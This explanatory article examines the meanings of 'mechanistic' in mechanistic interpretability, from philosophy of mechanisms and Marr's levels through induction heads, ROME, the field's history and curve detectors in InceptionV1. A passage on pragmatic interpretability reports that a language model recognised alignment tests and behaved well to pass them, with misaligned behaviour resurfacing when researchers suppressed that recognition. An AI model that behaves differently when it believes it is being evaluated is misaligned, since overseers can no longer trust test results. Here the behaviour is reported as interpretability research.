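# What "mechanistic" means in mechanistic interpretability

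## Background: mechanisms, levels and neural network circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining what happens inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data, not from a programmer. Its makers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore study trained networks, from small image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots, somewhat as a biologist studies an organism that nobody designed.

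The word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning in the field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers also disagree about which tasks belong to the field. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour from interpreting that part, and reserves the term for the interpreting. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call finding that part the leading task that defines the field. Three readings of the word underlie these differences.

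The causal-mechanistic reading comes from the philosophy of science. A result is mechanistic in this sense if it shows how a behaviour arises from parts of the network that act on one another in an organised way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field ultimately seeks such explanations, which biologists and neuroscientists also give.

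Others mean reverse engineering. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". This approach treats the network like a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. The engineer's job is to recover the procedure it follows.

"Mechanistic" is also used to name a research community. Williams and colleagues prefer a broad use of the word, but they mention a narrow one that covers mainly the people around two series of articles, the Circuits thread in the online journal *Distill* and the Transformer Circuits thread from the AI company Anthropic. When the word is used narrowly, readers learn who did the work but little about what kind of explanation it gives.

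### What a mechanism is

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that to explain something is to derive it from a law of nature. This account suits parts of physics but fits biology badly. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), found 302 journal article titles that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it. The philosophers who started from biologists' practice of explaining by mechanism are known as mechanists, and they have spent decades working out what biologists mean by the word.

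The standard point of reference is the definition in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a termination condition. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do. Machamer and colleagues insist on including both. They point out that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such.

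Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization". They worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish keeps attention on linear processes, when many biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger system around them. Later mechanists simplified the definition further. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly adopted, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This version no longer requires a mechanism to be regular or to serve a function. It also doesn't require cogs, a designer, or parts that each sit in one place, so it doesn't rule out a neural network.

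Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate their definition with the heart:

- The phenomenon is the pumping of blood.
- The parts are four chambers, four valves and the blood itself.
- The activities are the contracting and relaxing of the chambers and the blocking of backflow by the valves. The blood plays a passive role, since the other parts move it.
- The organisation is partly spatial: on each side, blood passes from an atrium through a valve into a ventricle, and through another valve into an artery. It is also temporal, because the chambers have to contract in the right order and at the right moment.

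In a mechanism, the organisation matters as much as the parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a mantle clock with a pile of sand. Rearranging the clock's parts stops it, but rearranging the grains doesn't change the pile's mass, which is the sum of their masses.

Some cases in between are harder to classify. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* gives the example of a flowing liquid. The flow results from interactions among molecules, but swapping the molecules around doesn't change it. A definition of "mechanism" that includes this case may end up covering everything, while one that leaves it out may exclude a good deal of science. Neural networks raise the same problem. Every output of a network results from causal interactions among its parts, so on a loose enough definition, any description of its insides would be mechanistic.

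Hochstein also recommends distinguishing mechanisms from descriptions of them. An account of how the heart works can be right or wrong, which is not true of the heart itself. The same distinction applies to the components at work in a network and a published diagram of them.

### Events and capacities

Philosophers call an explanation etiological if it gives the history behind an event, and constitutive if it describes the inner workings that a capacity consists in. In an example that Hochstein takes from the philosopher Carl Craver, a car crashed because someone had cut the brake line and the driver was drunk. That explanation is etiological, while an explanation of how brakes stop a car would be constitutive.

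A single phenomenon can have both a historical and a constitutive explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historical explanation for a balloon's expansion is that the temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and so strike the wall with greater force. The gas law, which relates temperature to volume and pressure, adds nothing to the constitutive explanation because it only states in general terms that gases behave this way. Mechanists call such a model phenomenal, meaning that it describes inputs and outputs but leaves out the relevant structure between them.

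We can ask how a trained network came to have an ability, or what that ability consists in. If a model can translate French, the first question is about its training data and the course of its training, and the second is about which components of the finished network do what. Barez and colleagues include both kinds of work in their survey, but researchers who study circuits mostly ask what an ability consists in, which an account of training does not answer.

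### Marr's three levels

The algorithmic reading of "mechanistic" comes more from cognitive science than from the mechanists, particularly from the vision researcher David Marr (1982). Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds. Addition maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7, whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. Marr explained why the machine adds rather than, say, multiplies by pointing to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for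 each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. These conditions provably define addition.

The middle level is representation and algorithm. The cash register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine. A different notation may require a different procedure. Even within one notation, several procedures often give the same totals, so observing inputs and outputs is not enough to determine which algorithm a device uses.

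The bottom level is the physical realisation, such as the wires and transistors of the register, or the brain and pencil of a child who does the same sum in the same way. Marr regarded the three levels as only loosely connected, so a phenomenon may need explaining at just one or two of them. He thought his contemporaries neglected the top level. He compared researchers who hoped to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly.

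Mechanists also speak of levels, but they mean levels of parts within wholes. In an example from Machamer and colleagues, the opening of a sodium channel is a component of the mechanism that depolarises a nerve cell, and depolarisation is a component of the mechanism by which nerve cells signal to one another. Researchers in each field stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach parts they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions and seldom go down to quantum physics, while interpretability researchers generally stop at the numbers inside the network and don't examine the chips.

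Marr's algorithm, on the other hand, is another description of the cash register, not a part of it as a valve is part of the heart. Whether a correct description of an algorithm already describes a mechanism is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents both sides. Marr held that the top level is independent of implementation details, while others reply that nobody can judge a computational explanation without looking at the mechanisms underneath.

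### The working vocabulary of neural networks

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which resembles the biological cell only loosely. It takes in several numbers and puts out one. Neurons stand in layers: the input, for example the brightness of each pixel in a picture, enters at the first layer, every later layer computes on the results of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the output. The number that a neuron puts out for a particular input is its activation. In a simple network a neuron computes

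activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are activations from the layer before, each w is the weight of one connection, b is a constant, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A large positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron pushes the later one up; a negative weight means that it pushes the later one down. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay the same. The activations change with every input.

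Most current language models are transformers, whose distinctive component is the attention head. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it calculates a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's list. The weights depend on the text, so the same head can link different words in different sentences. A layer usually contains many heads working in parallel.

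Designers build networks from neurons and heads, but these may not be the right units for explaining how a network works. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so researchers often work with features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations (a fixed pattern across many neurons), that responds to one describable property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Williams and colleagues warn that the literature also uses "feature" for the property itself, and that this causes confusion.

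A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons as the nodes V and weighted connections as the edges E. A circuit is a smaller graph C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. They add that it should be minimal, so anyone who calls something a circuit is claiming both that its components carry out the behaviour and that fewer would not be enough.

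Researchers look for circuits both by observing a network, which means reading its weights and recording its activations, and by intervening on it. Observation alone can reveal correlations that do not explain the network's behavior. For example, blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a mental task, but it does not explain how the person performs it.

Ablation and patching are the usual interventions. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or its average value, and measures how the output changes. In patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Italy with "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the Italian run into the French run changes the answer from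 "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

These experiments provide causal evidence, not just correlations, but they do not immediately show what the component computes. Similarly, cutting a radio's power cable silences it, even though the cable does not decode the signal.

### Six questions for each study

A mechanistic explanation can fall short by leaving out a necessary step. Machamer and colleagues give an example from biology, where researchers studying protein synthesis wanted to know how a cell joins amino acids in the right order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the energy supply and the site of assembly, but no step that could put the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call such an account a mechanism sketch because it has gaps, or boxes whose contents nobody can yet describe. Craver (2006),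 in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds that a filler term can hide such a gap, because naming a missing part makes the account look finished.

James Watson's diagram of the following year had the opposite fault. It included parts, activities and an order of events, but it was wrong. Adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, Watson proposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes and that each kind of amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. Biologists found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA is, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs greatly, so its holes could not account for so many different proteins. Watson had described a possible mechanism, but the actual one involves messenger RNA and transfer RNA, which pair up by hydrogen bonding. Machamer and colleagues conclude that a false account of a mechanism can make a phenomenon just as intelligible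 as a true one.

It can also be uncertain whether a part exists. In 1949 the cell biologists Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was a product of the staining. As evidence, they made similar-looking structures from materials much like those in the stains. Serious doubts ended after Palade found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area and collect there. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, discovering what the part does confirmed that it was real. An explanation needs working parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow Craver's remark that one could dice any system into cubes, but the cubes would explain nothing because they perform no operations.

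Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem. One popular method, the sparse autoencoder, uses a second network to break activations down into features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that these features are not a unique decomposition of the original network's activity. Williams and colleagues find this less troubling, since biology also has several good ways of dividing up an organism, and the best one depends on what the researcher wants to know. That seems right, but a division is good only if its parts do something that bears on the phenomenon.

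Six questions follow from these standards. Few explanations in any science would fully satisfy all six, and how much detail or accuracy is enough depends partly on what the explanation is for.

1. Is the phenomenon specified? A study should state which behaviour it explains, on which inputs, and how it measures that behaviour. The point is a practical one, because most of the field's successes, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.
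2. Are the parts real parts? There should be evidence that the neurons, heads or features in the account are working units of the network and not products of the method that found them.
3. Is each part's causal role known? It is not enough that removing a part changes the output. The account should state what the part takes in, what it does with it, and what it passes on.
4. Is the organisation known? The account should show which parts act on which others, in what order and through which connections, without a gap between input and output.
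5. Are all and only the relevant parts included? Mechanists call this constitutive relevance, and their best-known test for it involves intervening on the part to change the whole and on the whole to change the part.
6. Is the account how-actually or only how-possibly? A different mechanism might produce the same behaviour, and a study should give evidence that the network uses the one it describes.

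## How researchers use the word "mechanistic"

### Olah's coinage

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The aim of the opening article was to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah has since confirmed more than once that he wanted a name to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

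A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter most to a network's output. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "dog". For each pixel i, a researcher can compute

saliency(i) = |∂s / ∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel and s is the score for "dog". The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Plotted over the photograph, the values form a heat map, in which the dog's ears and muzzle might light up. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but not what it does there. One neuron may combine two ears and a muzzle into a head, or the network may simply react to the texture of fur.

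By 2020 researchers had begun to doubt that the maps showed even that much. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Olah and his co-authors instead read the weights to work out what each neuron computes from the neurons before it.

The name made sense in its original setting, because in 2020 machine learning research mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Saphra had found that over three times as many papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Language model researchers, however, had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally. Most of them already looked inside their networks, so a term that meant "not saliency" did little to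 distinguish newcomers from them.

The newcomers arrived in 2021, after several of the Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues (2021) then gave the first explicit definition, comparing their work on transformers to a programmer trying to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". The network's weights correspond to the binary, which is a compiled program. Compiling usually discards the programmer's comments and variable names, so anyone who has only the binary must work out what each stored value represents.

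The comparison fails in one respect, because nobody wrote source code for a trained network. A binary normally has source code, so a reverse engineer's reconstruction of that code can be right or wrong. A network's weights may not correspond to any short program that people could read.

Elhage and colleagues define the field by its goal and don't specify its methods. The organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop defined it in similar words and added that researchers often pursue the goal by examining weights and activations. Neither definition mentions causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the meaning was then almost bound to widen, because reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it first. Many researchers soon applied the term to any work that examined a network's internals.

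### Four uses

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses that are now current:

- The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, at the level of the activations in between.
- The broad technical use covers any research that describes the inside of a model, including its weights or activations.
- The narrow cultural use covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
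- The broad cultural use covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Even the narrow technical use of "mechanistic" is looser than the mechanists' use. Saphra and Wiegreffe take "causal mechanism" from the theory of causal models, where it is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). One such function is enough, so a single ablation that changes the output could count as mechanistic. A mechanist would still ask which other components are involved and how they are organised.

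The uses come apart when one applies all four to the same work. Induction heads are the easiest case. Language models readily continue patterns from earlier in a text, so a model that receives the sequence ABABA will predict B. Olsson and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic traced this ability to attention heads that work in pairs:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. Both Bs now carry a record that an A came just before them.
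2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, operates at the final A, where the model has to predict what comes next. It gives high attention weights to earlier positions that carry the record "preceded by A", which are the two Bs.
3. The induction head copies information from those positions to the final A, and this raises the score of B as the next token.

The same heads work for other tokens too, so they can complete an unusual surname that appeared earlier in an article. Induction heads count as mechanistic in all four senses of the word. The account of them is causal, describes the inside of the model, and comes from the group that made the term popular.

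A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may never use it. Some early probes were even weaker evidence because they seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Probing is therefore mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if the researcher adds an intervention, but it is mechanistic in the broad technical sense either way. In the narrow cultural sense, the answer depends on who trained the probe. Language researchers were publishing probes by 2016 and members of the newer community publish them today, so the same method can be "mechanistic" in one paper and not in another.

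ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, is harder to classify. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model sentences about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Using a form of activation patching, they disrupted the activations for the subject's name, then restored activations one location at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The results pointed to the middle layers, and the researchers could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights in one layer.

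The patching experiment meets the narrow technical definition at least in part, since it intervenes on activations between input and output. But Neel Nanda, a leading member of the community, sorted the work differently in a 2022 guide to the field. He classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to the ROME paper, yet he classed ROME itself as something else. (Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.)

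One could defend Nanda's classification by arguing that ROME aims to edit a model rather than explain it. But the same argument would exclude much of the community's own work on steering models, so it can't be the whole basis for the distinction.

| Work | Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside | Broad technical: looks inside | Narrow cultural: comes from the community | Broad cultural: interprets AI |
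|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, for part of the path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | Only with an added intervention | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Yes |
| ROME | Yes for locating a fact, no for editing it | Yes | No, according to Nanda's guide | Yes |
| Saliency map | No | Doubtful, since it describes only the input | At first no, now sometimes | Yes |

The two broad uses exclude almost nothing here, so calling a paper mechanistic in either sense conveys little about it. The narrow uses differ on whether probes and ROME count as mechanistic. They also differ on saliency, because the community has started using gradient-based attribution again. A researcher can now use the kind of method Olah wanted to exclude and still call the work mechanistic.

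### Evidence for two communities

Both cultural uses assume that a separate community exists, or once did. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), their main professional body, added an interpretability track to its conference.

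The people who took up mechanistic interpretability often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had been persuaded that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 these researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on online forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publishing such results at all because they feared this would speed up dangerous capabilities.

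The two groups could therefore easily overlook each other. Many NLP researchers did not know that a community was growing on the forums, and popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability started their language-model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022.

Charities tied to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, also gave the newer community millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became a main way into interpretability for people from other fields. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that established NLP researchers later adopted the label partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

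When the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was repeating their work. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". He later wondered whether the main difference between mechanistic and other interpretability was "the authors' social network".

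Nanda's 2022 guide also supports this suspicion. Nanda gave no strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, but wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its "culture" and "research taste". Because Nanda is an insider, his description is better evidence than complaints from rivals.

The complaints are mostly tweets that Saphra and Wiegreffe selected. They show that some researchers were annoyed, but not how often papers in one group failed to cite the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sorted the papers themselves, using the lead authors' "networks and background". They counted lead authors as mechanistic if they had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or AI alignment community. Groups sorted by social ties would be expected to differ in their social ties. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also not neutral, since their own earlier papers fall on the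 NLP side, although they discussed the work with Olah and Nanda.

They do not count who cites whom, which would be a better test. But much of their history doesn't depend on the sorting, because the workshop dates, the grants and the earlier papers on patching are all on record. The evidence for two separate literatures is good, but there is weaker evidence that most uses of "mechanistic" simply reflect which literature an author belongs to.

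### Attempts to fix the meaning

Some researchers have tried to make "mechanistic" a technical term again, with a stricter meaning. Geiger and colleagues (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2024), among others, reserve it for a complete causal pathway from a model's input to its output. Supporters of this requirement often use causal abstraction, a formal way to check whether a simple causal model matches a network under intervention.

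Under this requirement, induction heads would no longer qualify. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that a researcher would also have to show how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attention to the earlier Bs becomes a prediction of B. The requirement would exclude most of the field's early work, and few researchers have adopted it.

The philosophers also want a finished explanation to have no gaps, but they treat a mechanism sketch, such as Zamecnik's diagram, as a step towards the mechanism. This suggests that completeness is better used to measure how far an explanation has progressed than to decide whether to call it "mechanistic".

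In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose defining the field's explanations as those that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation is about the neural network, not the software around it. A language model only assigns a probability to each possible next token. In a chatbot, other software chooses a token from those probabilities, feeds it back into the model and may run a web search. If a chatbot gives the right population for a city because it looked the number up, an explanation that cites the search is about the system rather than the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations that rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

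They acknowledge that this condition has a drawback. People deal with whole systems, and when a system uses tools or combines several models, an account of one network may explain little of what the system does. Their reason for the condition is historical rather than philosophical. The field settled on explanations of models, which they call a historically contingent fact.

An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions are real. As an example of a non-ontic explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each step in it causes the next, but the aether does not exist. They also cite Varma and colleagues (2023), who asked why some networks first memorise their training examples and only later learn a general rule, and answered that training favours the more "efficient" circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class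 this answer as non-ontic because it depends on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. This is debatable, since efficiency here means roughly how strong an output a circuit produces for the size of its weights, and researchers can measure both.

It's harder to show that a feature inside a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that no obvious test exists. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations change the output as expected, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong. The argument is weaker when a rival explanation predicts the same measurements, so its strength depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for rivals.

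"Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. An explanation of why a heated metal rod expands has to include that its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average. As with the balloon and the gas law, it is not enough to answer that all metals expand when heated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. An explanation can be ontic without being causal-mechanistic. For example, "the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but describes no steps.

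Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss falsifiability separately. A claim is usually called falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The account of induction heads is falsifiable because it implies that removing the heads should damage a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and an experiment could show otherwise. The claim that a head "helps with language" is much harder to falsify because it is consistent with almost any observation.

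Induction heads are also model-level, and attention heads are real units of the network, although a researcher still has to show that the record "preceded by A" exists in the activations. The causal-mechanistic condition is harder to meet because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a chain without unexplained gaps. A strict reader would therefore reject induction heads for the same reason as under the end-to-end requirement. A linear probe without an intervention fails this condition more clearly because it shows only a correlation.

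Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't intend "mechanistic" as praise. They expect some non-mechanistic work to be useful, and ask only that researchers not call such work mechanistic.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Neither proposal has settled what the word means. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* found no shared definition in 2026, but it lists assumptions that many researchers work with instead. They assume that a network's activations hold the values of internal variables, called features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can understand to some degree. This view is close to the reverse-engineering reading, but it assumes much of what a study would have to prove.

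Usage can shift even within a paper. The introduction to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* applies the term to the whole process, including the search for the circuit. Only the paper's survey of earlier work reserves it for interpreting circuits.

In that paper, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two count. They then made 100 transformers for each program, with different architectures and weights, and compared the networks' internal representations. Their score for how far two groups of networks share an interpretation was high for networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. By this standard, two networks can have the same interpretation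 even if their parts differ. A mechanist would still want to know which parts do the sorting in each network, and the reverse-engineering reading leaves that out.

The largest recent change is in the goal of the research. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. But Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, had come to think that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Around the start of December, the company's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to completely reverse engineer networks and would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI.

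The team now measures its progress by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought. The team changed its approach partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It had judged them by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations with few active features, but could not tell what a given error meant for understanding the network. The team learned more from a proxy task. It had predicted that classifiers built on the sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

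The leading example of pragmatic work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

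The subtraction comes close to the narrow technical use because it is a causal intervention on the inside of a model. But it does not explain how the model recognises a test, so a mechanist would say that the mechanism is still missing. The DeepMind team likewise says that its own new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, though it considers the semantics unimportant. The team does not reject the older goal for everyone, and says that more ambitious work might succeed with time.

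Critics reply that the two goals are hard to reconcile. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a forum post, objects to judging interpretability by its results on safety tasks. The concern is that projects survive because they beat simpler methods on some metric, whether or not anyone understands the network better afterwards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also describes the field as split into an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. Both camps belong to the same community, so the narrow cultural use of "mechanistic" does not distinguish them.

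### Whether the community reading is a rival

The causal-mechanistic and reverse-engineering readings both have a standard that an explanation can fail to meet, but the community reading has no such standard. Suppose two laboratories, one in the mechanistic interpretability community and one outside it, train the same probe on the same model and publish the same results. On the community reading, only the first laboratory's paper is mechanistic. Both papers explain as much about the model, so "mechanistic" in this sense cannot describe the explanation.

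It is reasonable to define a science as whatever its practitioners do, a view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention before they choose a technical definition. Chemistry departments, for example, decide in practice what counts as chemistry without misleading anyone. But "mechanistic" described explanations before it named a field, and readers may take it in the older sense. They may then think that a probing study labeled "mechanistic" offers causal evidence when it reports only a correlation.

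The community reading therefore describes who uses the word and does not compete with the other two readings as an account of explanation. It still influences them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restricted their definition to models because the community happened to study models. If the community turns to whole systems of agents and tools, that reason for the restriction will no longer hold, but the standards for explaining by mechanism will not change.

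## Curve detectors in an image classifier

In 2014, researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced InceptionV1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Nobody trained it to detect curves, but some of its neurons respond to them. In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues studied these neurons in the Circuits thread. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook use the study as their main example of how to explain an AI system by its mechanisms.

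InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Each neuron therefore has many copies, which take their input from different patches of the layer before, and researchers count all the copies as one neuron. If the patches are five positions wide and five high, the activation at position (i, j) is

a(i, j) = f(Σ w_c(u, v) · x_c(i + u, j + v) + b)

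where x_c is the activation of neuron c in the layer before, u and v each run from −2 to 2, and the sum covers every c, u and v. As in a simple network, b is a constant and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights from one earlier neuron to one later neuron form a grid of 25 numbers. The grid shows where in the patch the earlier neuron pushes the later one up and where it pushes it down.

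### Finding the neurons

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examine ten neurons in the fifth layer. They claim that curves themselves make these neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve and to hardly anything else; and that together the ten respond to curves at all angles.

The researchers began with feature visualisation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons it always produced images of curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety among the images. This is causal evidence, because the method adds to the image only what raises the activation. But the images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron might respond to something else at ordinary levels of activation.

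The researchers therefore looked at photographs too, focusing on neuron 379, which fires in 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained curves at the expected angle, while curves that were too flat or slightly rotated produced weaker responses. Many of the strongest responses were to clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that neuron's contribution to the sum in the formula, and found that the contributions came from the curved edges.

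Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, but strong activations are so rare that, across the whole dataset, most images labelled "curve" would activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling mistakes. They also argue that strong activations matter more because they influence later layers more, so they weighted the probability p(x) of each activation by its size x, giving x · p(x). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. This leaves much of the output unexplained, although some images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves contained faint ones.

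Drawings gave clearer results, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Simple drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons responded whether or not a shape was filled in, and whatever its colour. They responded less to sharp angles, and more as the researchers rounded an angle into an arc. These results count against the idea that the neurons recognise a fixed set of curved objects. However, barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers accept that the detectors are fragile.

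### Tracing the circuit back to the pixels

To explain how the neurons come to respond to curves, the researchers had to know what the earlier neurons do. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sort the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. They call the families ad hoc, and they spent only a few minutes on some neurons. The curve family has better support, because when the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one of the ten neurons gradually stopped firing and the next one started.

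The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, by Kästner and Crook's count:

1. Many neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position.
2. Neurons in the second layer combine each filter with its reverse, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker.
3. The third layer assembles these edges into lines and very small curves. About a quarter of its neurons are line detectors.
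4. The fourth layer contains early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
5. The fifth layer contains the ten full curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and no longer respond to opposite ones.

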